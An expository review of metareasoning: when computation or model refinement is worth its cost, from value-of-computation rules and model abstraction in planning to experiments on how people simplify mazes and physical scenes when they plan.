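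Hay and colleagues showed that, in their formal setting, the myopic rule recommends a computation only when an ideal planner would also compute something. If the rule recommends stopping now and in every state that further computation could lead to, stopping is best. The van example doesn't meet that condition, because the rule would recommend more computation once the driver knew the tide was high.

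The myopic rule is optimal if each computation improves the decision less than the one before it. But the Radner–Stiglitz result in the last section shows that the first small amount of information is often worth nothing, and the myopic rule is least reliable in those cases. In Hay and colleagues' simulations of a choice among 25 options, the rule quickly reached a point where no single computation could change the choice, and lowering the penalty for each computation then brought little further improvement.

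They did better with a "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of computations but only about one option at a time. They also used the value of information in Go to choose which opening moves a program should simulate further and when it should stop. On a small board, at 10,000 simulations a move, their program won 64% of games against a version that used the standard search method of the time. The standard method was developed for problems in which every trial has real consequences, so it avoided simulating moves that looked bad. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and a move that looks bad may be worth simulating if it could turn out to be the best.

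The value of a computation also depends on how much time will be left to think afterwards. Sezener gives the example of a chess player who is short of time and ignores a complicated move because there won't be time to think through the complications. A one-step calculation can't account for this because it assumes that no more thinking will follow.

The one-step rule is still in use. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a planner with a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop. The planner can refine each predicted step up to four times, and it continues only while the estimated improvement from the next refinement is large enough. It is trained to estimate how much a refinement will reduce the prediction error. This reduction is easier to measure than the effect on the final decision, but the two can differ, as in the example of the cent and the dollar, because a refinement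 may correct a large error without changing which action is best.

### Estimating the value between two bounds

In 2018, Callaway, Gul and colleagues, in *Learning to select computations*, proposed a way to look further ahead without solving the whole process. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, starts from the observation that the gain from thinking usually lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. It should be at least the gain from one computation followed by immediate action. It can't be more than the value of perfect information, which is the gain from learning everything relevant at once. The method estimates the value of a computation as a weighted mixture of these, minus an allowance for cost:

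VOC(c) ≈ w₁ · VoI₁(c) + w₂ · VPI + w₃ · VPIₛ(c) − w₄ · cost(c)

VoI₁ is the one-step gain before costs, and VPI is the value of perfect information. VPIₛ is the value of perfect information about only the factors the computation bears on, which helps when a problem has many factors and the planner will never need to know most of them. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. The weight w₄ is at least 1, since one computation may lead to others that have their own costs.

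For the van's first step, the one-step gain is 0 and the value of perfect information is 8 minutes. An ideal driver carries out 1.8 steps on average, so 1.8 is a sensible value for w₄, and the method then deducts 4.5 minutes for computation. With a quarter of the weight on the one-step gain and the rest on perfect information, the estimated gain is 6 minutes and the net value is 1.5 minutes. This estimate is below the true net value of 3.5 minutes, but it is positive, so the driver works out the tide.

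The method learns its weights by trial and error on many sample problems. It scores each set of weights by how good the resulting decisions are, minus a penalty for the computation used, and uses the scores to choose the next set to try. Most of the work is therefore done before the planner makes a real decision.

Callaway and colleagues first tested the method on predicting which of two outcomes would occur, where a correct prediction earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The planner could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a deduction from its score for each. The method came within 5.2% of the best possible performance at every deduction size, and where gathering more than one piece was worthwhile, it beat the myopic rule by 20.3% on average. A separate analysis of the same task showed why mixing the two bounds helps. When the deduction was small, the true value of a computation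 depended heavily on the value of perfect information. When the deduction was 100 times as large, the one-step gain was enough, because the planner would rarely gather a second piece.

In choices among two to five options, the method scored 0.654 on average, against an ideal of 0.660. The myopic rule scored 0.60. A planner that always did all the thinking it was allowed scored only 0.20, because the penalty for thinking outweighed the benefit. The blinkered rule scored slightly higher than the new method, at 0.656, but its original form doesn't apply to planning a sequence of moves. The third test required such planning, along branching paths with a reward or penalty hidden at each point. The method earned 0.392 per move in that test and the myopic rule earned 0.307, while uncovering every reward and penalty before moving led to a loss of 1.74.

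All these figures leave out the time spent choosing computations. To include it, Callaway and colleagues imagined an emergency manager with 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado badly damages. The manager has one supercomputer, and each simulation of the damage to one city takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. A single simulation may not be enough to show that a city is safe, so the myopic rule may assign it no value. The new method took a few thousandths of a second to choose the next simulation, and it led to better decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities. The advantage was larger with 30 cities.

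The scenario suits the method because each simulation takes far longer than deciding whether to run it. The method assumes that the planner has an exact model of how its computations work. The time needed to calculate the exact value of perfect information grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. The tests support the claim that looking more than one step ahead helps, but only in small problems whose structure the researchers had specified.

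### Choosing where to stop and think

In the van example, the driver does all the thinking before leaving. A planner that can also think along the way has more to decide. For example, a robot that may find a door shut can go and look at it before working out a detailed route through it. *When to Plan* (2026) trains an agent to choose repeatedly throughout a task between reacting quickly and spending time on a plan.

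Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, also consider where an agent should plan. They simulated a robot crossing a radioactive area on a grid. The robot absorbs radiation while it plans as well as while it moves, so the amount it absorbs during a computation depends on its position. The states of its metalevel process therefore include its position as well as the progress of its planning. At each point, the robot can plan a little longer, choosing how thorough to be, or take the next step of its current plan.

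Solving this process for each new map would take too long, so a neural network learned from 10,000 practice problems when to plan and when to move, using summaries of the map and of the planning so far. In one test run, the robot planned briefly at the start, moved to a spot with low radiation, planned there for longer, and then paused to plan only once more on an 80-step journey.

The researchers measured how far each method's total cost on 1,000 new problems exceeded that of a perfect plan that took no time to find. In the radioactive area, an earlier myopic method had 2.4 times the excess cost of the new one, and a method that planned only at the start had 2.9 times. The myopic method accounted for the high cost of planning at its current position, but not for the lower cost of planning elsewhere soon after. Removing the new method's control over how thoroughly it planned made almost no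 difference here, so most of its advantage came from looking further ahead.

The second test was a racetrack with two finish lines, and the nearer one might be blocked. The robot could find out only by reaching the obstacle. The learned policy used a simple plan to get there and planned more if the way was blocked. Compared with the learned policy, the myopic method had 37% more excess cost, and the method that planned only at the start had 30% more. The robot may keep moving while it thinks, so time spent thinking can change its situation even though the computation itself affects only its plan.

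Both tests took place in simulation, and the robot had an accurate model of its surroundings apart from the possible obstacle. Budd and colleagues also note that the part of the system that decides when to think can't make the route planner detour to a better place for thinking, so the robot can use a safe spot only if its route already passes through one.

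## What adding a factor to a model is worth

The van driver's calculations so far have used a ready-made model, which left out marathons, flat tires and many other things that might affect a delivery. The driver could work out the value of news about the bridge only because the bridge was already in the model. A planner also has to decide what to include in the model, and that decision has its own benefits and drawbacks.

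### Small worlds

Savage called a restricted set of possibilities like the driver's a small world. It consists of the states the world might be in, the acts available, and the consequence of each act in each state. For the van, the states are "bridge open" and "bridge closed", the acts are the two routes, and the consequences are travel times. A larger small world makes finer distinctions. It might divide "closed" into "closed for a ship", which delays the van by a few minutes, and "closed for repairs", which lasts all day. Savage called the largest world of all the grand world. It contains every event and every act the decision-maker could ever face.

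French (2015), in *Cynefin*, quotes the passage in which Savage contrasts two proverbs. Taken literally, "Look before you leap" would require people to choose a policy for the rest of their lives, allowing for everything that might happen. Savage thought this was ridiculous and beyond human power, even for planning a picnic. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" allows people to limit a decision to a world small enough to apply the first proverb. Savage thought they had to do this, but he wrote, "I am unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds", and left the choice to judgment and experience.

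Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains why Savage wanted this restriction. Savage's axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent. People reach consistency by comparing their snap judgments and revising those that clash, as Savage did when his answers to a puzzle of Maurice Allais's proved inconsistent. They can finish only if they can consider everything they might later learn. In a larger world, they will examine likely events more thoroughly than unlikely ones, and Binmore argues that they would be foolish not to reconsider their judgments when an event they neglected occurs.

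A small world can also be too small for its purpose. French cites work by Bordley and Hazen showing that a decision-maker whose small world leaves out connections between events can appear to choose irrationally. For example, a driver who overlooks that the same storm would close both the bridge and the ring road may rely on one as a backup for the other.

### Signs that a model is too small

Laskey and Lehner (1994), in *Metareasoning and the problem of small worlds*, treat building and revising a small world as a decision one level above the decision the model is meant to support. The ideal way to check a small model would be to compare its results with those of a model of the full world, but nobody can build one. In *Conflict and Surprise* (1991), Laskey points out that calculating exactly whether to revise a model would require having already revised it. She therefore looked for warning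 signs that are easier to compute.

Her starting point is that every model rests on background assumptions that are probably true but might not be. Evidence e changes the odds that they are false:

odds after e = odds before × P(e | assumptions false) / P(e | assumptions true)

Suppose the van driver's model assumes an ordinary day, but one day in 100 has a marathon. The driver finds three quiet side streets all jammed, which would happen one time in 1,000 on an ordinary day and half the time during a marathon. The odds of a marathon rise from 1:99 to about 5:1, so the model is probably wrong. But the driver needs a model of marathons to know the figure of one half, and left marathons out to avoid the work of modeling them.

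Observations that are improbable under the current model aren't a reliable sign that the model is wrong. When there are many observations, any particular combination of them is improbable, just as any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses is. Laskey instead compares the model with a "straw model", a crude alternative that nobody believes but that is easy to calculate with. Jensen and colleagues proposed one in 1990 that treats all the observations as unrelated. If a patient has one symptom typical of measles and another typical of a broken leg, this straw model may fit better than a medical model that expects symptoms to come from a single disease. Laskey proved that if the current model is right, the chance that a straw model fits the evidence more than 1,000 times better is less than one in 1,000. The planner has to choose the straw model before seeing the evidence, since anyone can invent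 one afterwards that predicts exactly what happened.

Kim and Valtorta's *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* presents a program they wrote that makes straw models by removing factors. Their invented medical example links test findings to breast and liver cancer, and includes the patient's age, gender and alcohol use. The straw model keeps only the cancers and the findings. For a patient with a lump, a positive X-ray and diabetes, the straw model fitted better than the full model, which associates lumps with women and diabetes with men. Treating the findings as unrelated did not reveal this conflict. A model with fewer factors can therefore help show that a larger one doesn't suit a particular case.

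Laskey also suggests attaching "rebuttals" to parts of a model, which are conditions under which those parts don't apply. The driver might note that the usual travel times don't hold on race days, and revise the model after seeing a race notice. This takes less work than modeling races, but checking for every rebuttal also takes time.

Another of Laskey's tests needs no alternative model. A planner can calculate from a probabilistic model how well the model should predict on average, then compare that figure with the model's record over many uses. In *Bayesian Meta-Reasoning* (1992), she shows how to make this comparison separately for cases that share a feature. If the driver's model predicts badly only on Fridays, it probably lacks a link between the day of the week and another factor. The test can identify only features the planner already records, and if there are many of them, some will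 by chance seem linked to bad predictions.

A planner that keeps revising in this way may not need to hold a large model at any one time. In *The Bounded Bayesian* (1992), Laskey describes an agent that compares its current model with one alternative at a time and keeps whichever is more probable given all the evidence so far. She proved that if the agent has a finite set of models, one of which is correct, and keeps returning to each of them, its forecasts will eventually match those of the correct model. However, the agent must remember all its past data, and the process may take longer than a real forecaster can wait.

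### The price of a refinement

None of these signs shows which revision would be worth the effort. *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (Poh and Horvitz, 1993) gives a way to calculate a revision's value. Its example is a host choosing whether to hold a party outdoors or indoors. For the host, an outdoor party has a utility of 1 if it is sunny and 0 if it rains, and an indoor party has a utility of 0.57 if it is sunny and 0.67 if it rains.

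The host puts the chance of rain at 40%. At that probability, a party outdoors is worth 0.60 on average and one indoors 0.61, so the host plans to stay in. The 40% is a rough estimate, and the host thinks a more careful assessment could give any value from 30% to 50%, all equally likely. Outdoors is better if the chance of rain is below about 39%, and there is a 45% chance that the assessment will put it there. Moving the party outdoors would then gain between 0 and 0.10, or 0.05 on average. The assessment is therefore worth 45% of 0.05, or about 0.0227. Poh and Horvitz round the switching point to 38% and get 0.0224.

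The general formula for the expected value of refinement is

EVR(R) = E[ maxₖ μₖ ] − maxₖ E[ μₖ ]

R is the refinement, and μₖ is the expected utility of action k in the refined model. Before refining, the planner has only a probability distribution over each μₖ. The first term is the average value of the best action after refinement, and the second is the value of the action that looks best now. The value of information uses the same subtraction, so the result is never negative before accounting for the effort of refining the model.

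Poh and Horvitz apply the formula to three kinds of refinement. Quantitative refinement makes the probabilities or utilities already in the model more precise. The host might refine the probability of rain, or think harder about how much guests would enjoy an indoor party. Conceptual refinement changes the categories. The host might split "rain" into "downpour" and "drizzle", or add an action such as holding the party on the porch.

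Structural refinement adds a factor that affects others, such as wind speed, which affects the chance of rain. Suppose the host estimates that rain has a 70% chance on windy days and a 20% chance on calm ones. If two days in five are windy, the overall chance is still 40%, and a host who doesn't know the day's wind should stay indoors as before. If only one day in five is windy, the overall chance is 30%, and the party should be outdoors. A factor that the planner can't observe is thus useful only if thinking about it changes the overall estimate. If the host can check the wind before choosing, the factor is useful even when the estimate stays at 40%, because holding the party indoors on windy days and outdoors on calm ones raises the average utility from 0.61 to 0.736. This is the ordinary value of information, which Poh and Horvitz treat as a special form of structural refinement. They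 also showed that no structural refinement can be worth more than perfect information, which is worth 0.258 for the party.

The porch is never the best place for a host who knows the weather, because outdoors is better in the sun and indoors is better in any kind of rain. It is attractive only as a compromise when the host is unsure. On current estimates it is worth 0.614, against 0.62 for outdoors and 0.61 for indoors. (Outdoors has moved ahead because in this version of the model a drizzle does not completely ruin the party.) Whether the porch is worth considering depends on how wrong the estimate of 0.614 might be. Given the ranges the host assigns to the porch's utilities in a downpour and a drizzle, its true value lies between 0.594 and 0.634. It has about one chance in four of beating outdoors, usually by very little, so assessing it properly is worth about 0.0011.

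The table compares this with the other refinements, supposing that each takes effort worth 0.01.

| Refinement | Current choice | Chance of changing it | Expected gain | Gain minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the chance of rain | Indoors | 45% | 0.0227 | 0.0127 |
| Assess preferences for indoors | Indoors | 33% | 0.0044 | −0.0056 |
| Split rain into downpour and drizzle | Outdoors | 17% | 0.0008 | −0.0092 |
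| Consider the porch | Outdoors | 25% | 0.0011 | −0.0089 |

Only the first is worthwhile. These gains follow from the utilities and ranges that Poh and Horvitz state, but several differ from the gains they print. They give 0.00568 for the porch because they used a wider range for its value than their stated utilities allow, but the porch fails the test at that figure too. Their figures of 0.027 for preferences and 0.3008 for splitting rain are arithmetic errors. The rain figure is impossible, because no plan in the split model can be worth more than 0.63, and the host already has one worth 0.62.

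### When to stop refining

A larger model may also take longer to solve. Poh and Horvitz therefore subtract two costs to get the net value of a refinement:

net value = EVR(R) − cost of making the refinement − extra cost of solving the larger model

When a consultant advises a client, interviewing people about their preferences usually takes much longer than solving the model. The interviews take hours, and a computer solves the model in almost no time. For a program that builds its own models, the solving time may matter more, because each added factor multiplies the cases to consider.

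Each refinement changes the value of the next, so finding the best sequence would mean searching through all of them. Poh and Horvitz propose a greedy procedure instead:

1. Estimate the net value of each available refinement, as if the planner would act immediately afterwards.
2. Make the refinement with the highest net value, if that value is positive.
3. Repeat with the new model.
4. When no refinement has a positive net value, solve the model and act.

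The host would start by getting a better estimate of the chance of rain. If the new estimate is 30%, outdoors leads by 0.10, and no plausible revision of the host's preferences could reverse that, so assessing them is now worth nothing. If the new estimate leaves the two places tied, assessing preferences is worth almost 0.009, twice as much as before. That is still too little to justify the effort, as are the gains from the other two refinements, so the host stops and chooses.

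The procedure needs probabilities for how each refinement will turn out. Poh and Horvitz suspected that experienced analysts have a good sense of these, and that a program could collect statistics from models it had built before. They had not yet tested either idea in real decisions. The method also can't put a value on a factor nobody has thought of.

### Leaving factors out of a plan

Planning programs often have the opposite problem. They start with a detailed description and need to cut it down. *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning* (Dearden and Boutilier, 1997) gives a method for doing this in Markov decision processes, the model of repeated choices described earlier. Standard methods for solving these go through every state, which is slow when there are many factors. The 1997 method removes the factors that matter least to the rewards and solves the smaller problem.

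One of their examples is a robot that fetches coffee. At each step, it receives a reward of 0.8 if its user has coffee and 0.2 if the robot is dry. The full model has 64 states, built from six binary factors: whether the user has coffee, and whether the robot has coffee, is in the office, is wet, and has an umbrella, and whether it is raining.

The method chooses among the factors by measuring how much the reward could still vary once each one is known. Once we know whether the user has coffee, the reward can vary by only 0.2, depending on whether the robot is wet. If we know only whether the robot is wet, the reward can vary by 0.8. Whether the user has coffee is therefore the more important factor, and the planner keeps it. The planner must then add every factor that affects the ones it has kept. The robot can deliver coffee only if it has some and is in the office, so the planner adds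 those two factors. The resulting model has three factors and eight states.

The robot's plan in this small model was the best available in all but one of the 64 original states, and finding it took 2% of the time. The exception is the state in which it is raining and the robot could pick up the umbrella before going out. The small model doesn't include rain, so the robot leaves without the umbrella.

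If the model had kept track of whether the robot is wet, it would also have needed to include rain and the umbrella, since both affect whether the robot gets wet, and it would have returned to its full size. The computation a factor adds therefore includes the computation for everything needed to predict it. Here, including wetness, which is worth at most 0.2 per step, would have multiplied the number of states by eight.

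Dearden and Boutilier also proved a limit on how much a planner can lose by using the smaller model:

loss ≤ βδ / (1 − β)

δ is the largest difference in reward between states that the small model treats as the same. β is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of each reward the further off it is. In the coffee example β is 0.95 and δ is 0.2, so the loss can't exceed 3.8, while the best possible total is 20.

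They then tried three simplified models of a larger version with 2,048 states. In the full model, the value of the best plan ranged from 22.4 to 42, depending on the starting state.

| States in the model | Seconds to solve | Average loss | Largest loss | Limit on loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.34 | 8.26 | 19.6 | 20.9 |
| 64 | 1.03 | 3.27 | 7.39 | 7.6 |
| 256 | 9.74 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2,048 | 1,588 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

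Moving from 64 states to 256 took less than nine seconds and saved about 3 units on average. Moving from 256 to the full model took another 26 minutes and saved 0.22 units. Unless 26 minutes of computing mattered very little, a planner following the rule would have stopped at 256.

Other problems simplify less well. In a second test, a robot had to shape, clean, paint and join two objects, with a separate reward for each task. The only simplified model available reduced 512 states to 32, and the average loss was about 6 on a scale of 20. Large savings are likely when a few goals account for most of the reward, but here the rewards were spread over several.

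The limit on the loss is also an absolute amount, which can be misleading. The small model ignores the umbrella because staying dry matters little compared with coffee, but staying dry is the only reward left if the robot can't get any coffee. One remedy is to use the small model's plan as a default and restore the missing detail when there is time. Dearden and Boutilier used the 64-state model to estimate long-term values and had the planner look ahead from its current situation with every factor included. Looking one step ahead gave an average loss of 3.35, no better than the small model's own plan, but looking four steps ahead reduced the loss to 0.45. The four-step search took about a second per decision, while the one-step search took less than a thousandth of a second.

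### Why one factor at a time can fail

Dearden and Boutilier rank factors individually and add the best ones first. They note that the best single factor may not belong to the best pair. Suppose a robot earns 1 for leaving a parcel in the correct one of two rooms, and 0.3 for staying dry. If a planner knows only whether the robot is dry, the reward can still vary by 1. If it knows only the address on the parcel, or only the room where the robot left it, the reward can vary by 1.3, because neither fact alone determines whether the delivery was correct. Being dry therefore ranks first. But if the planner then adds either the address or the room, the reward can still vary by 1, whereas with the address and the room together it can vary by only 0.3. A planner with space for two factors should therefore choose the address and the room, but the ranking would lead it to include being dry, the least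 important of the three.

The address and the room are complements, like the two hidden coins in the matching bet. Ranking factors individually gives the best set of a given size when each factor contributes separately to the reward, as when a robot earns one amount for coffee and another for staying dry. Otherwise, finding the best set generally requires comparing all sets of that size.

Poh and Horvitz's greedy procedure has the same weakness, because it values each refinement as if no other would follow. They suggest looking two refinements ahead when no single one seems worthwhile. A planner that had already included being dry could then find that the address and the room are worth adding as a pair, but it would still miss three factors that are useful only together.

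## What people include when they plan

Psychologists have tested a theory in which people evaluate a whole simplified model at once, rather than one change at a time as in Poh and Horvitz's procedure. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) use the term "construal" for the simplified model a person plans with, which contains only some of the task's factors. They propose that people choose a construal by weighing its usefulness against its complexity, and call this value-guided construal.

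In their theory, a task consists of cause–effect relations. In a living room, for example, walking into the couch stops you, and pulling the coffee table moves it. A construal is a subset of these relations, and the planner acts as if the rest did not exist. Someone whose construal includes the table but not the couch may plan to pull the table backwards, expect no trouble, and then stumble over the couch.

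A plan can therefore look good in the construal and turn out badly in the room. Ho and colleagues score a construal by what happens when the person carries out the plan in the real task, minus one unit for each relation included:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

VOR stands for "value of representation". π_c is the best plan according to construal c, U(π_c) is the utility of following that plan in the full task, and |c| is the number of relations in the construal.

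### One maze

Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes. Each maze is an 11-by-11 grid with black walls forming a plus sign in the middle and seven blue obstacles. A person uses the arrow keys to move a dot from a starting square to a goal. Each obstacle counts as one relation, which is that the dot stays where it is when a key press would move it into the obstacle. Each move reduces utility by one unit, so including an obstacle in the construal carries the same penalty as one extra move.

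A blog post about the research, also titled *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, describes a maze whose shortest route goes through the upper left. Obstacle A blocks another route through the lower right. If A were gone, that route might be better, so A belongs in the construal. Removing obstacle B or C wouldn't change the best route, so the planner can ignore both.

Suppose the upper route takes 16 moves and the lower one would take 12 if A weren't there. A planner who includes only A takes the upper route, for a total of 17, which is 16 moves plus 1 for including an obstacle. Adding B and C leads to the same route and raises the total to 19. A planner who includes no obstacles heads for the lower right and runs into A. In the simplest version of the theory, the plan doesn't change once the dot is moving, so the dot may push against A forever. Ho and colleagues give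 each successive move 1% less weight than the one before, which makes being stuck forever about as bad as 100 moves. The best construal therefore contains A alone. In general, an obstacle is worth including if doing so saves more than one move, which means its benefit–cost ratio exceeds one.

Seven obstacles allow 128 construals. Ho and colleagues calculated the best plan for each construal and how well that plan would work in the real maze. Unlike ranking factors individually, this method accounts for obstacles that matter only in combination. It also takes far more work than planning once with all seven obstacles, so Ho and colleagues don't suggest that people do it. They used it to find out what an ideal planner would include, and then checked whether people include the same things.

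### What people noticed and remembered

In the first experiment, 161 people each navigated 12 mazes. After each maze, they saw its seven obstacles highlighted one at a time and rated how aware they had been of each on an eight-point scale. People generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that an ideal planner would include.

Reports like these are indirect evidence, and people might notice an obstacle just because they pass it. Ho and colleagues therefore designed four "critical" mazes in which some obstacles affected which route was best but were far from that route, for example because they closed off the other side of the maze. The obstacles disappeared at the first move, so people had to plan in advance. Afterwards, people saw an obstacle in its true position and a copy in a false position, and said which was right. They remembered distant obstacles that mattered better than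 nearby ones that didn't.

In a third version, the screen hid each obstacle until the person moved the mouse over it. Ho and colleagues could then see which obstacles people looked at while planning.

The table gives the effect sizes. Each figure compares two obstacles whose predicted chances of inclusion differ by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between obstacles.

| Measure | Mazes | Difference for the obstacle more likely to be included |
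|---|---|---|
| Awareness, from 0 to 1 | Original | 0.133 higher |
| Awareness, from 0 to 1 | Critical | 0.175 higher |
| Choosing the true position | Critical | Odds 1.9 times as high |
| Confidence in that choice, from 0 to 1 | Critical | 0.104 higher |
| Uncovering it with the mouse | Original | Odds 2.0 times as high |
| Uncovering it with the mouse | Critical | Odds 2.2 times as high |
| Time spent looking at it | Original | 17% longer |
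| Time spent looking at it | Critical | 45% longer |

Some obstacles may be easy to remember because of how the maze looks or which way the dot goes. Ho and colleagues checked this with two new groups who did not have to plan. One group saw the same patterns for as long as the original participants had spent planning, and watched for a red dot. The other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along the path that an earlier participant had taken. After allowing for what these groups remembered, the theory still predicted the planners' recall almost as well, with odds 1.8 times as high. The effect on confidence shrank from 0.104 to 0.039, so a large part of it came from seeing the maze or moving through it.

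Ho and colleagues also compared the theory with ten other predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the goal and how often a standard search program would run into it. Value-guided construal was the best or second-best predictor of every measure.

### Adding objects along the way

People's models therefore resemble the ideal construal, but these experiments don't explain how people arrive at them. Ho suggested one possibility in TheScienceBreaker's *How do people see, simplify, and solve problems?*, which is to start with the simplest construal and add details only as needed. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, developed a rival theory that works in much this way. For a maze, it has four steps:

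1. Start with a model that contains only the dot, the goal and the central walls. Plan a route and imagine taking the first step.
2. Compare the next step with the maze on the screen.
3. If an obstacle is in the way, add it to the model and plan a new route from there.
4. Keep going until the imagined dot reaches the goal. Objects that haven't mattered for a while may drop out of memory.

The planner never has to estimate the value of an obstacle. Doing so would be circular if it required planning with the full model first.

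The two theories usually agree, because an obstacle that blocks an attractive route tends to affect the choice and also appear in the simulation. They differ over obstacle A if the planner imagines the upper route first. An ideal construal still includes A, because a plan made without it could go wrong, but a just-in-time planner leaves A out because it never encounters A in its simulation.

Chen and colleagues reanalyzed the maze data using the version of value-guided construal that had fitted best, in which the planner can revise the construal along the way. In the memory test, the just-in-time predictions correlated with people's recall at 0.95, compared with 0.93 for value-guided construal. The difference was larger for the obstacles people uncovered with the mouse, where the correlations were 0.88 compared with 0.65 in the original mazes and 0.95 compared with 0.74 in the critical ones.

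The mouse version may favor the just-in-time theory, though. People had to uncover an obstacle to learn whether it was in the way, so they couldn't pick out the useful ones beforehand. In the memory test, where people could see the whole maze, the two theories were almost equally accurate.

### The falling ball

A second task separated the theories more clearly. People saw a picture of a ball above a set of fixed bumpers and predicted where it would land. On some trials, they then saw one bumper in its true position and in a slightly different one, and chose the correct one. In the first experiment, with 220 people, the theories made similar predictions and both did well, with correlations of 0.87 for just-in-time and 0.82 for value-guided construal.

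Chen and colleagues then designed scenes with two kinds of bumper. The ball was certain to hit an "irrelevant" bumper, but removing that bumper would almost never change which of five buckets the ball landed in. The ball had about an even chance of hitting a "relevant" bumper, and a hit would send it into a different bucket. Value-guided construal predicts that people will remember the relevant bumpers better, because leaving one out would change the answer. The just-in-time theory predicts that they will remember the irrelevant bumpers better, because every simulation hits those and only half hit the relevant ones.

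Fifty people took part, and Chen and colleagues reused the settings from the first experiment without adjusting them to the new data. The just-in-time predictions correlated with what people remembered at 0.84. The correlation for value-guided construal was −0.65, so people tended to remember best the bumpers that an ideal construal would leave out.

Two further experiments, with 100 people each, tested whether people were only remembering what they had looked at. In one, the ball passed straight through bumpers of a certain color. People remembered a bumper less well when it had that color, and the difference was largest for bumpers that the ball would otherwise have hit early in its fall. The other used teleporters, which moved the ball from an entrance to an exit elsewhere in the scene. Swapping the entrance and the exit hardly changed how the scene looked, but it changed which bumpers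 the ball would hit. People chose the right position for 69% of the bumpers it would hit, and did no better than chance on the others.

So people seem to represent whatever their simulation encounters, even when it wouldn't change the decision. This makes sense if simulating is how they find out what matters. A person can't tell that a bumper makes no difference until they have imagined the ball bouncing off it, and by then the bumper is already in their model. In the ball task, people predicted an outcome rather than choosing an action, and the decisive experiment was small. But the just-in-time theory also did better in the mazes, where people had to choose.

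If people plan like this, their models will depart from the rule in two ways. A delivery driver who imagines crossing the bridge may include traffic lights that the van would pass on any route. The same driver may never think about a new bypass that has made the ring road faster, because the imagined trip doesn't go that way. Someone who imagined more routes would include more factors, whether or not they were worth including.

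### When it is cheapest to include everything

Chen and colleagues also asked which method of planning would be most efficient. They generated 40 random mazes with between five and ten obstacles each, and scored each method by

V = E[U] − α · computation − β · representation

E[U] is the expected utility of the route, which falls by one for each step. Computation is the number of positions the planner examines while searching, and representation is the number of obstacles in its model. α and β set the penalty for each. Besides the two theories, Chen and colleagues tested a planner that always included every obstacle and one that included a random selection.

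The just-in-time method had the highest score for most combinations of α and β. On average, it also used fewer obstacles than value-guided construal. In one maze, the best construal contained every obstacle, while the just-in-time planner included about half of them. This is partly because value-guided construal chooses a model that has to work for the whole plan. It must include any obstacle whose omission could leave the dot stuck, even if most routes never go near it. A just-in-time planner can leave that obstacle out unless its route goes that way.

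Value-guided construal did best only when there was no penalty for computation and a small one for including an obstacle. When the penalty for computation was large but the penalty for including obstacles was small, including everything did best. A planner that models the full maze searches for a route only once, while a just-in-time planner searches again whenever it meets an obstacle. Including everything can therefore take less effort than working out what to leave out.

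This result depends partly on the kind of factor. An obstacle in a maze rules out some squares without adding possibilities, so including it makes the search little harder and may even make it easier. But keeping track of whether Dearden and Boutilier's coffee robot was wet multiplied the number of states by eight. Including everything would be much less attractive for a planner whose factors multiply the states in this way.

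### How attention limits the model

Chen and colleagues, like Ho and colleagues, apply the same penalty for each object a planner includes. But some obstacles seem easier to leave out than others, depending on where they are. In *How attention shapes simplified mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming (2025) proposed that visual attention works like a spotlight that takes in neighboring objects together. They and Christina He give a fuller account in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*.

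Researchers reanalyzed two of the earlier maze experiments and found that people who were aware of an obstacle also tended to be aware of the two nearest to it and less aware of the two farthest away, even after allowing for how useful each obstacle was. They then ran a new experiment in which 35 people had six seconds to plan while keeping their eyes on the center of the screen. The same pattern appeared even though eye tracking showed that people mostly kept their eyes still.

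In all three datasets, people came closer to the ideal construal when the useful obstacles were mostly on the left or mostly on the right. When useful obstacles were on both sides, people found it harder to ignore the useless ones in between. Some people concentrated on one side of the maze whether or not this helped, and those who did so in one type of maze usually did so in the other.

To account for this, the researchers replaced each obstacle's predicted chance of inclusion with an average over the obstacles within three squares of it. This raises the predicted chance for a useless obstacle next to a useful one and lowers it for a useful obstacle surrounded by useless ones. The new version predicted people's awareness better in all three datasets. In the new experiment, the improvement came entirely from mazes with useful obstacles on both sides, and the original version did slightly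 better on one-sided mazes.

The effort needed to include a factor may depend on what else is in the model. For example, an obstacle beside one the person is already attending to may take almost no effort to include, and more to ignore.

A reviewer of the study suggested that people might simply be tracing their route through the maze with their attention. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues replied that this can't explain why people often represented obstacles far from the route they took. But people could have represented those obstacles while tracing a route they later gave up, as the just-in-time theory would predict. The researchers suggest that attention might act as a coarse early filter, with simulation then choosing among the obstacles that get through.

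People finished the mazes faster on trials where their awareness was further from the ideal construal, which seems to conflict with the idea that an ideal construal helps people plan. The researchers suspect that this is partly because people solved one-sided mazes faster for reasons the theory leaves out. The mazes were also easy enough that people solved 95% of them in under 20 seconds without straying far from the best route, so a better construal could help only a little.

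### Familiar places and hidden factors

All these scenes were small and static, and most of the experiments kept everything in full view. The instructions also made clear which object to follow. In both the mazes and the ball task, an object matters only if the dot or ball reaches it. The just-in-time method relies on these features because it finds new factors by comparing the next imagined step with the scene. A driver at home can't see whether the bridge is closed and has to remember that bridges sometimes close. The experiments don't show how such a thought comes to mind. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may search their memories step by step in a similar way, but they have not tested this.

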